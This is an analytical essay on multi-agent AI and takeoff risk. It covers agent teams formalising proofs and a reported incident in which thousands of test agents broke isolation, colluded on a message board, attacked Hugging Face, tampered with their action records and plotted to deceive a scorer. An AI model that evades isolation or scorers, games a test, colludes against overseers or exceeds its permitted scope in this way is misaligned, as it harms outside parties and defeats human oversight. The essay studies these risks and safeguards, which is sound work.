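The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents showed that they do. Staff chose the problem as one of several famous open questions and divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with one another. They asked some groups to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

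Nearly 100 agents solved a problem similar to Navier–Stokes, about fluids with no viscosity (internal friction), in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had received this kind of help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also describes them as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

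While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. They therefore did most of their thinking between messages. If 10,000 agents had all run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of continuous work. A single agent working at the same speed might have needed much less time, because large groups duplicate effort and follow many dead ends. But even a tenth of that, about 10 years, would be far too long for a takeoff of days to months.

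Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected putting it into Lean to take years. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to see how far Claude could get. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a small team launched the run and that people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. They also occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish one important theorem soon.

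The agents divided up the rest of the work themselves, using a shared map of how the theorems depended on each other. Each entry was a single statement to prove. Agents chose their next statement from the map and could use anything other agents had already proved. In the first attempts, without this map, agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

The map came from Prove2Me, a platform that Peng developed with other researchers. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) says anyone can start a project on the platform and anyone's agent can contribute. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind much of this work, says people and agents can work on different parts of a project at the same time.

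Agents also checked one another's work. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's argument, and the other agreed and gave up its planned approach. On the fourth day, an agent found that a step its colleague expected to finish in days depended on a theorem the team had expected to take months.

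The finished proof used about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean and two independent programs checked it, and one of the two programs also confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the version in Lean's main library. This comparison matters because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a statement other than the intended one.

Later runs were faster. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new model formalized the theorem in 30 hours during testing, about a ninth of the original time.

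The third project was about symmetry. A cube, for example, has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and mathematicians call such a collection a group. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean.

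People had a larger part in this project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and say the agents began with a blueprint. According to a Chinese press report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 small tasks. The work exposed 34 notable problems in the published record. In the most serious case, a step in a 1986 proof was false, and the system worked with two group theorists to prove a new theorem that filled the gap.

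### What the proofs imply about a takeoff

In all three projects, people chose a goal that would be met once there was a proof, and many agents worked on limited parts of it. This resembles Drexler's picture of AI services, except that in at least two of the projects the services were copies of one model. The projects show that very difficult intellectual work doesn't need an agent with open-ended goals.

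The teams were still goal-directed. When the Fermat agents found a route closed, they looked for another, and kept doing this for 11 days. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hard problems require this kind of persistence. Here the team persisted while its members worked on individual theorems, and the goal remained bounded.

However, proofs are an unusually good task for a team. Lean prevents false results from entering a proof, so errors can't multiply as they did in Kim and colleagues' unchecked teams, and agents can build on one another's work without trusting one another. A team trying to improve an AI model has to run an experiment to test an idea, and the result may be ambiguous. Its goal of making the next model better is also harder to state formally than Fermat's theorem, which fits into one line of Lean.

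People also gave these teams much of their structure, such as separate groups, a blueprint or a shared map. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and answers, but have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear place in a hierarchy. Two weeks after its publication, investigators described a large group of agents that had been peers of this kind and had created a hierarchy for themselves.

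### How separate tests became a joint project

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had its own task and budget. It had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test designers estimated that about 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness didn't give access to the flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated.

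METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

The agents all used the same internal store of software packages, and some noticed traces of the others there. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the store. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions.

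The agents all wanted a passing score. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, explains in a summary that they needed only four hours to work out how the test generated its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

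OpenAI wasn't using that kind of scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days on an obstacle that didn't exist. This is a common-cause failure, since similar models read the same paper and drew the same wrong conclusion. Having many agents didn't correct the mistake, because new ones learned it from the message board.

An agent with a large budget became the main coordinator. It had the same task as the agent that started the board, and that agent passed on its notes when its own budget was running low. The new agent reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and not try to "own everything". It assigned work to hundreds of other agents, some of which divided up their assignments further. METR estimates that it issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% on 9 July to 5% on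 11 July as other coordinators took over.

The agents also invented rules. They named owners for jobs and used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared work. When one owner stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over the job. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender.

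Many agents saw that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and gave up the idea when a third agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. But such concerns rarely changed what agents did. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack.

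This looks like the conformity that De Marzo and colleagues measured, but the agents also had a reason to change course. Another agent had just found a way into Hugging Face, so joining the attack seemed much more useful than it had a few hours earlier. The quotation shows that peers' behaviour mattered to at least one agent, but not how many would have joined without that influence.

The activity declined early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why they stopped, but suspects that an outside process shut them down. The agents had still not found what they were looking for when Hugging Face locked out the remaining ones the next day.

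Not all of the agents stopped. Another wave found the message board after 13 July, and agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems. METR's investigation did not cover these later events or how training had produced the behaviour. Because most of the transcripts were extremely long, METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them. These analysis agents made mistakes, and some of METR's anecdotes may make the group look better organised than it was. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that they were deceptive.

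OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had already been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR also points to reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

### Did the group act as a unified agent?

The message-board group had some of the properties in the single-agent premise but not others.

| | Fermat team | Message-board group |
|---|---|---|
| One system | No | No |
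| Goal-directed | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent goals | Yes, for the purpose of the proof | In part |
| Open-ended goals | No | None found in the period METR studied |

No single decision-maker controlled the message-board group. METR traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that only nine had received work that originated with the main coordinator, so shutting down the coordinator would probably not have stopped the group. Agents also overwrote one another's work, and one complained that somebody "reckless or malign" had changed a file it was relying on.

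The group was nevertheless goal-directed. It chose projects because they might lead to a passing score, dropped those that failed and moved hundreds of agents to a more promising one within hours. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments gathered information at the moment an agent finished its test, when that agent could no longer use it, so they made sense only in a group. Tomašev and colleagues had proposed watching for groups that can do what no member can, and this group would have been a good candidate for such monitoring.

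Whether the group had a coherent goal depends on what the agents cared about. Each agent had its own test. If the agents cared only about their own scores, they had a common interest in deceiving the scorer but no common goal. If each agent instead valued everyone's score equally, the group would meet Harsanyi's conditions for having a utility function of its own.

The strongest evidence for a common goal is that some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of passing, and an experiment would reduce that to zero but raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. The group would lose 0.3 expected passes but gain 1. An agent that counts all scores equally would therefore run the experiment, even though it would have no reason to if it cared only about its own score.

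But the volunteers often believed they had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. Other volunteers had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and thought the scorer would fail them anyway. If an agent's own chance is zero, even a slight preference for helping others is enough to make it volunteer. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" and agreed. Another had invented one of the riskier experiments but cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing, because completing it might have kept the agent from passing.

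The reasons agents gave for joining the attack fit this mixture of motives. METR's analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and recorded every reason each one gave. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group, and 25 mentioned an assignment or the division of work. But METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Agents shared useful discoveries even when they gained nothing by it. The group was therefore more unified than a set of rivals would be, but less unified than a single agent with one ranking of outcomes.

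The goal was limited to one test, but 66 of the 100 agents also sought shared infrastructure or login credentials, and some argued that more general capabilities would help everyone. Omohundro predicted this resource-seeking, which here arose from a task with a defined result and a limited budget. It supports Minsky's warning that even a narrow goal can justify taking resources. OpenAI's instructions limited how the agents could complete the task, but the agents knowingly ignored those limits.

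### Which of Drexler's safeguards were missing?

Drexler argued that designers could make collusion among AI systems hard by training them differently from one another, giving them opposing roles and limiting their communication. OpenAI was not trying to follow this advice in its test, but the incident shows what can happen without these safeguards.

| Safeguard | In the incident |
|---|---|
| Different training | Missing: about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal model |
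| Opposing roles | Missing: the agents all had the same kind of task |
| Limited communication | Planned, but failed within a day |

Similarity between the agents seems to have made cooperation easier. Agents often understood messages that seemed to METR to contain too little information to make sense. METR suggests that they shared unstated context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The remaining 5% or so of agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, so using a second model from the same developer did not prevent collusion. A model from another company might have behaved differently, but the incident provides no evidence either way.

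The agents also had no conflict of interest to limit their cooperation. One agent's pass did not disadvantage another, and no agent was assigned to expose cheating. If OpenAI had rewarded some agents for reporting the others, joining the board would have been riskier. The rewards might not have worked if the reporting agents were also inclined to help their peers, but they would at least have given those agents a reason to report cheating.

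METR searched all its transcripts and found no agent that tried to report the cheating to a person, and only three to six that considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been about 1 in 400. This suggests that either each agent's chance was even lower or the agents shared a reason for saying nothing. Some thought that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to contact anyone. Giving agents an obvious way to report problems is a much simpler safeguard than training several different models, although agents might still choose not to use it.

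Isolation was the only one of Drexler's safeguards that OpenAI tried to apply, and it depended on a package store that wasn't designed for the purpose and didn't keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI had also found agents misusing the store a few days earlier. It paused several tests, replaced the store with a fresh copy and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. Agents were communicating again by the next afternoon. This shows that isolation is hard to maintain when agents are trying to get around it, and that other safeguards need to work even if isolation fails.

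The failure isn't specific to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents also found collusion, along with sabotage and failures to coordinate.

Most of Drexler's safeguards were absent from the mathematics projects too. The Fermat agents were copies of one model and communicated freely. Some checked others' statements, but all were working toward the same proof. Lean protected the result by rejecting any false proof, no matter how many agents endorsed it, so colluding about the mathematics would have been pointless.

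However, even a checker that reliably catches bad proofs may be open to tampering. ExploitGym also had an automated scorer, and agents that couldn't pass honestly targeted it. A team of provers given an impossible theorem and a way to interfere with the checking software might do the same. Anthropic's use of outside programs to recheck the Fermat proof is therefore a sensible precaution, as is keeping the final check away from the agents that wrote the proof.

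### Rival accounts of the incident

Commentators interpreted the incident very differently. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says the agents "built an organization" and describes a nightmare scenario in which such a swarm attacks banks, hospitals and power companies. The software developer Simon Willison calls the incident an "accidental cyber-attack". Both are partly right. The agents did create roles and rules. The attack was accidental in that OpenAI did not intend it, but the agents carried it out deliberately.

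OpenAI's explanation was reward hacking, which fits the reasons the agents gave and the results of the honesty experiments on o3. Reward hacking explains why an agent would cheat on its own test, but not why agents with separate tests would share their discoveries or give up a chance of passing.

Training may explain the cooperation. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, agents that found a message board full of requests and assignments may have treated it as a normal team project. Developers would then have separately produced the cheating by rewarding scores and the teamwork by rewarding collaboration, and the two combined when isolation failed. METR did not investigate this possibility. If it is correct, the training that makes agent teams good at proving theorems could also make unplanned groups more capable.

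Techdirt, a technology news site, rejected the term "rogue" AI, and there is a good case for doing so. "Rogue" suggests a system that has turned against its makers for its own purposes, whereas these agents were trying to get the score that OpenAI had told them to earn. People also made the incident possible when they gave agents impossible tasks without realising it, connected them to a shared store and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

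The word is easier to defend if it only means that the agents knowingly broke their instructions. Many recognised that the attack was out of scope and continued anyway. That behaviour is just as worrying even if the people who ran the test were to blame, because other developers will also make mistakes, and some will give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, saw the incident as a prediction come true. Much of it matches what theorists of AI risk had expected. Agents that could not reach a goal directly looked for another route, acquired resources and interfered with the process meant to judge them. Yudkowsky and Soares's selection argument predicts the search for another route in particular.

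The single-agent premise fits these events less well. Writers who expected one system to pull ahead and defend its goals did not predict a crowd of agents with separate tests, temporary leaders and a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score them. Yudkowsky's fallback argument from 2008, about AIs pulling ahead of humans as a group, fits better, because these agents identified a common benefit and began to coordinate within hours of finding one another. But they cooperated to pass a test, and most of those that joined the attack on Hugging Face seemed to have no other goal there.

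## How the sources of catastrophic risk change when no single agent leads

The attack on Hugging Face showed that a group of AI agents can do deliberate harm without forming a unified agent. Misalignment could therefore be a serious danger in a takeoff that no single agent leads. Whether it would still be the largest danger depends on the form the leading capability takes.

A fast takeoff could be driven by one unified agent, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008, or by many copies of one model, like the teams that proved theorems in 2026. It could also come from one developer running a varied set of services, as Drexler proposed, or from a market in which many developers sell services and their agents deal with one another. Each form satisfies different premises of the original argument.

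| | Too fast for people to correct mistakes | Decisive advantage | One agent with open-ended goals | Unintended goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unified agent | Yes | The agent has it | Yes | Probably |
| Many copies of one model | Yes | The copies or their owner may have it | Only if the copies act together | If one copy has them, the rest probably do too |
| Varied services, one developer | Yes, but other services may catch some | The developer has it | No | In some services |
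| Market of services | Yes, and nobody is in charge of the whole | No single company has it | No | In some services |

If alignment is difficult, misalignment is the largest danger from a unified agent, for the reasons the original argument gives. But if a developer built an agent that did exactly what its owner wanted, the largest danger would be misuse, because one person could control the world.

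If training gives a model an unintended goal, every copy of the model is likely to have it, and the copies only need to cooperate to be as dangerous as a unified agent. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests one way they might come to cooperate. It cites research in which language models could identify with a single running instance, a persona or a whole family of models. A conversation could easily change which one a model identified with, and this affected its behaviour. Copies that exchange messages might therefore come to see themselves as parts of one swarm. This is only a hypothesis, and most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face gave reasons related to passing the test, not helping the group. Copying also makes misuse easier, because someone who stole one model could run as many copies as the available chips allowed.

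If one developer runs many varied services, the developer has the decisive advantage, and misuse becomes the largest danger. People who wanted to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse to help. Obedient AI services would remove much of this obstacle. They could also help control public opinion. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that language models combined with autonomous agents could manipulate beliefs and behaviour across whole populations. Aligning each service better would not prevent this unless developers also trained the services to refuse such orders.

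In a market, rivals and governments can defend themselves with their own AI services, so one person's misuse is less likely to be decisive. But more people have access to dangerous services, and competition can lead to an outcome that nobody wants.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Accidents | Structural causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unified agent | Largest | Small once the agent is in charge | Small | Small once the agent is in charge |
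| Many copies of one model | Largest | Large | Large | Moderate |
| Varied services, one developer | Moderate | Largest | Moderate | Moderate |
| Market of services | Moderate | Large | Large | Largest |

These judgements are rough and should not be read as probability estimates. The leading capability could also change form during a takeoff, for example if one company bought up the others, or if a market turned into a single agent, as in the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

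### Why shared training matters

Varied services are safer than copies of one model mainly because they are less likely to fail together. Suppose one AI system, the worker, writes safety-critical software and another, the checker, reviews it. Each fails on 5% of jobs, and a dangerous error gets through only if both fail on the same job. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| Share of each system's failures that have a common cause | Both fail | Dangerous errors per million jobs | Chance that the checker fails when the worker has failed |
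|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 2,500 | 5% |
| Half | About 2.6% | About 26,000 | About 51% |
| All | 5% | 50,000 | 100% |

If half of each system's failures have a common cause, that cause makes both fail on 2.5% of jobs. Coinciding independent failures add less than 0.1 percentage points. Adding another checker with the same weakness would therefore reduce the rate of dangerous errors only from about 2.6% to 2.5%. If all failures were independent, another checker would reduce the rate from 0.25% to about 0.01%.

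The common cause might be a gap in the training data, a misleading document that both systems read, or a tendency to seek reward. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that such failures are hard to notice. When several agents confidently make the same mistake, the people monitoring them see what looks like genuine agreement.

A market with hundreds of sellers could have the same weakness as a single developer's copies, so buying services from different companies may not solve the problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect a small number of similar models to power many of the world's AI agents, because only companies with a lot of money can train the best ones. Much of the models' training data also overlaps.

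To replace the illustrative figures with real ones, researchers would have to give both systems a large set of jobs with known correct results and measure how often the checker misses the worker's errors, which can differ from the checker's overall failure rate. In the example, 10,000 jobs would produce about 25 joint failures if the systems failed independently and about 256 if half their failures had a common cause. The researchers could then compare copies of one model, different models from one developer, and models from different developers.

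The jobs would also have to include unusual situations and deliberate attacks, which are likely to expose shared weaknesses. Even then, tests might miss a system that hides errors only when it expects to benefit. And a risk estimate would have to account for how much harm each error could do, since most software faults don't endanger anyone.

Shared training also has an advantage. In a fleet of 1,000 self-driving cars, the developer can respond to one car's failure by correcting the software in all of them. If the correction is quick, Drexler calculates, each car has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever encountering that error. But correcting the software doesn't help if every copy fails at the same moment, or if the first failure is a catastrophe.

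Training AI systems differently can also cause failures. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule that they pull over to the left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Ideally, training would vary enough that systems don't all make the same mistakes, while still teaching them the same conventions.

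### The risks Drexler accepts

Section 14 of Drexler's 2019 report, "The AI-services model brings ample risks", begins with the risk that services could make dangerous agents easier to build. A full range of services would include designing AI systems, so a customer could use those services to build a self-modifying autonomous agent. Drexler accepts that such an agent could threaten human existence if people failed to direct or constrain it.

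He hopes people would by then have services that analyse AI designs and monitor systems in use, but these would help only if those in charge used them for defence.

A dangerous agent of this kind would be misaligned, but it would exist because somebody asked for it. Preventing it would partly mean controlling who can use the most powerful services, as with misuse. Drexler also expects services to help people who intend to do harm, in ways nobody has yet imagined, though other services could help detect and defend against them.

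Some of the other harms Drexler lists can occur without malice. A useful service can threaten other people's jobs, privacy, businesses or military security. These conflicts are hard to settle because both sides may have legitimate interests. Services could also harm people while pleasing them. Companies already use AI to make games more addictive and to surround people with opinions they agree with, and Drexler sees "enormous scope" for more capable systems to do this.

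Finally, connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, or someone might deliberately build one with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. Elsewhere in the report, Drexler imagines giving an AI system full access to the internet and training it to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet that share prices will fall, then spread false news or crash a power grid to make them fall. The owner would have asked only for money, so the harm would come partly from a badly chosen goal and partly from careless use.

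### Losing control to many systems at once

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described two ways that people could lose control to many AI systems. He thought failure would probably not be a sudden takeover by one powerful AI.

In one scenario, AI systems become very good at whatever people can easily measure. Machine learning can try many strategies and keep those that raise a score, so it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As AI systems make more decisions, companies increase their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces hide their failures. People correct the worst problems at first, but eventually the systems become too complicated to repair without AI, and that AI is also pursuing something easy to measure. Human reasoning gradually loses influence, and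 there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

In the other scenario, training produces systems that seek influence. They would perform well in training because doing so is a way to gain influence. If developers gave more power to systems that seemed trustworthy, the influence-seekers would learn to seem trustworthy. They would remain useful until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack left society unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. Some systems would then stop cooperating. The disruption would put others in situations they had never met in training, so failures would spread.

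Influence-seeking is misalignment in the ordinary sense, but it does not require a single agent. Christiano argued that the danger exists whether the reasoning happens in one computer or across an economy, and that a messy economy gives influence-seekers more opportunities. A market would therefore reduce the danger of misalignment only if its members caught influence-seekers before those systems became established.

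Both stories assume that people have deployed AI widely. Christiano thought this was less likely in a faster takeoff, where he expected the same problems to arise inside one laboratory and look more like the stereotypical sudden takeover. On this view, a takeoff lasting days to months is more likely to begin with one developer's systems than with a market. However, AI may already be widely deployed when the takeoff starts. According to Hammond and colleagues, groups of AI agents were trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to military commanders by early 2025.

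Readers complained that *What failure looks like* contains few concrete details, which makes it hard to judge how likely either story is. Journalists, courts and voters also have some experience exposing misleading statistics, and AI could help them. Whether that would be enough depends on how well developers can train AI to help with questions whose answers are hard to check. Christiano admitted to not knowing how often training would produce influence-seeking. The experiments on o3 show that training can strengthen a general strategy such as pleasing the grader, but they don't show that it produces a desire for long-term influence.

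### Harm without a culprit

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) focuses less on the goals of individual AI systems than on robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to continue no matter which agents carry out their steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

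In Critch's main story, the "Production Web", companies adopt AI management software because those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, and regulators can't keep up. People are happy with the cheap goods until they realise that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. In Critch's other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to keep up with the companies. All the versions end the same way because competition to produce more drives each of them.

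In one version with a fast takeoff, a company releases software for running automated organisations that look for profitable deals. Dozens of these organisations exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Early in the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and they divide up the planet to avoid fighting one another. Humanity eventually dies out, although no single agent ever takes control.

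It is hard to see why AI systems that served their owners well would let this happen. An honest adviser would warn company directors and governments that they were heading for extinction. A few governments control much of the world's economic and military power, and they would have strong reasons to make a deal to prevent it. Critch's stories avoid this problem partly by giving the companies' AI systems objectives that nobody fully understands, which is already a form of misalignment.

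Another assumption in the stories is that companies that protect people can't compete with those that don't. Suppose two groups of companies start with equal wealth. The first reinvests everything. The second spends some of its income on human welfare, so it grows at 95% of the first group's rate. When the first group is 10,000 times as rich as at the start, the second will be about 6,300 times as rich and own about 39% of their combined wealth. But if waiting for human approval halved the second group's growth rate, it would be only 100 times as rich and own about 1%. Critch's scenario is therefore much more plausible if protecting people takes time than if it only takes money.

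In Critch's "Flash War", two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate automatically with everything it has. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. This scenario does not depend on economic growth. Giving people the final decision doesn't prevent the war if their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. The malfunction is an accident, but it is fatal only because each country has chosen to deter the other by threatening all-out retaliation.

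*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of control. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill most of these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if no AI seeks power. These effects could reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to change the law.

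One objection to this argument is that people can keep legal rights and property after their labour stops being useful, as pensioners already do. But pensioners live in societies that depend on workers, and they can vote alongside those workers. It is less clear that governments would respect everyone's rights if they needed nobody's labour. As in the Production Web, much depends on whether AI advisers would warn people early enough and whether people would act on the warning.

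### Failures in networks and markets

While Critch and Kulveit describe whole societies losing control, Hammond and colleagues study smaller failures among AI agents. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, as in the driving simulations. Agents with different goals can come into conflict, even if each is perfectly aligned with its owner, because the owners may have opposing interests. Agents can also cooperate when people need them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

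Small errors can build up as agents pass information along. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions when given the original articles, but fewer than 60% when given versions that had been rewritten eight times. Malicious instructions can also spread. Hammond and colleagues describe another team's research in which a single image could compromise a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million.

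Neither experiment measures how likely a catastrophe is, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Hammond and colleagues expect agents with the same goal to coordinate better as AI improves, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse. They leave out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single AI, including the basic problem of alignment, and say little about the benefits of having many agents. Their work therefore supports the claim that a market would bring new dangers, but not that those dangers would be greater than the danger of misalignment.

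*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Ben Bariach and Harry Law, November 2026) applies similar reasoning to groups like the one that attacked Hugging Face. In its hypothetical example, a hundred fishing boats hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. The next time, more captains may ignore the warning.

If the odds that a boat ignores a warning rose by half after every trip, the share of boats ignoring warnings would grow from 10% to about 56% in six trips. A large enough fine would prevent this. Bariach and Law argue that AI agents so far have no equivalent of the laws, norms and reputations that restrain people. They want developers to take the rules and incentives of the agents' environment as seriously as the alignment of each model.

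Their "unruly swarms" are populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that aligning each agent separately would not make predictable. In an earlier online discussion, *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, one participant raised a strong objection to this view, arguing that the Hugging Face attack involved no group dynamic because every agent cared more about its goal than about obeying the law or avoiding damage. If so, developers should fix the individual agents first.

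The objection is partly right. Agents that reliably refused to break their instructions would not have taken part, however many messages they received. But METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have, so the group's organisation affected how much harm it did. The fishing example also includes ten captains who behave badly from the start. Better evidence for Bariach and Law's view would be a case where every agent was acceptable on its own but the group was still dangerous.

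Such cases are more likely when agents work for different owners. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a huge market of AI agents to develop without anyone planning it. Its effects would spread easily into the ordinary economy, where they could increase inequality and threaten financial stability. They propose designing such markets deliberately, for example with auctions that allocate resources fairly.

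In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If the combined actions of many agents then harmed someone, there might be no company responsible and no official with the power to remedy the harm. This would make structural harm harder to correct than harm from one faulty product, which its maker can withdraw.

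### Does it count as misalignment if every part does as told?

The ranking of risks in a market depends on the definition of "misalignment". In the narrow sense, an AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. In a broader sense, a whole system of people and machines is misaligned if it works towards results that the people affected by it don't want.

| | Narrow sense | Broad sense |
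|---|---|---|
| Agents break their instructions to attack Hugging Face | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| An AI raises profits by manipulating customers, after its owner asked only for profits | Disputed | Misalignment |
| Companies with loyal AI systems compete until people lose control | Structural | Misalignment |
| A false alarm sets off automatic retaliation | Accident and structural | Misalignment |
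| A ruler uses obedient services to seize power | Misuse | Misuse, or misalignment with the public |

The profit example is hard to classify because the AI did what its owner said but perhaps not what its owner meant. If the owner would have objected to the manipulation, the AI was misaligned in the narrow sense too. If the owner knew about the manipulation and was pleased with the profits, it was a case of misuse.

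There is a reasonable case for the broad sense of "agent". *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview with the philosopher Christian List, discusses his view that companies and states are best understood as agents with goals of their own. A market of AI services might also qualify, and it could then have the wrong goal even if each of its members had the right one. Critch prefers not to treat such processes as agents, to avoid confusion. The comparison with a company is also imperfect, because a market usually can't foresee obstacles and plan around them.

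In the broad sense, misalignment would almost by definition be the largest source of risk in a market, and arguably in all four forms, because nearly every disaster is a result that the people affected did not want. Pollution and arms races would count as misalignment even if no AI were involved. The broad definition therefore doesn't support the claim that the most important task is making individual AI systems follow their makers' intentions.

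A more useful question for deciding what to do is whether the harm would still happen if every AI did exactly what its operator intended. Perfectly obedient agents would have stayed out of Hugging Face's systems. But they would make it easier for someone to seize power, unless the law or other people prevented it. In the Flash War, more obedient systems would still retaliate after a false alarm. An agreement between the two countries to give up automatic retaliation could prevent the war.
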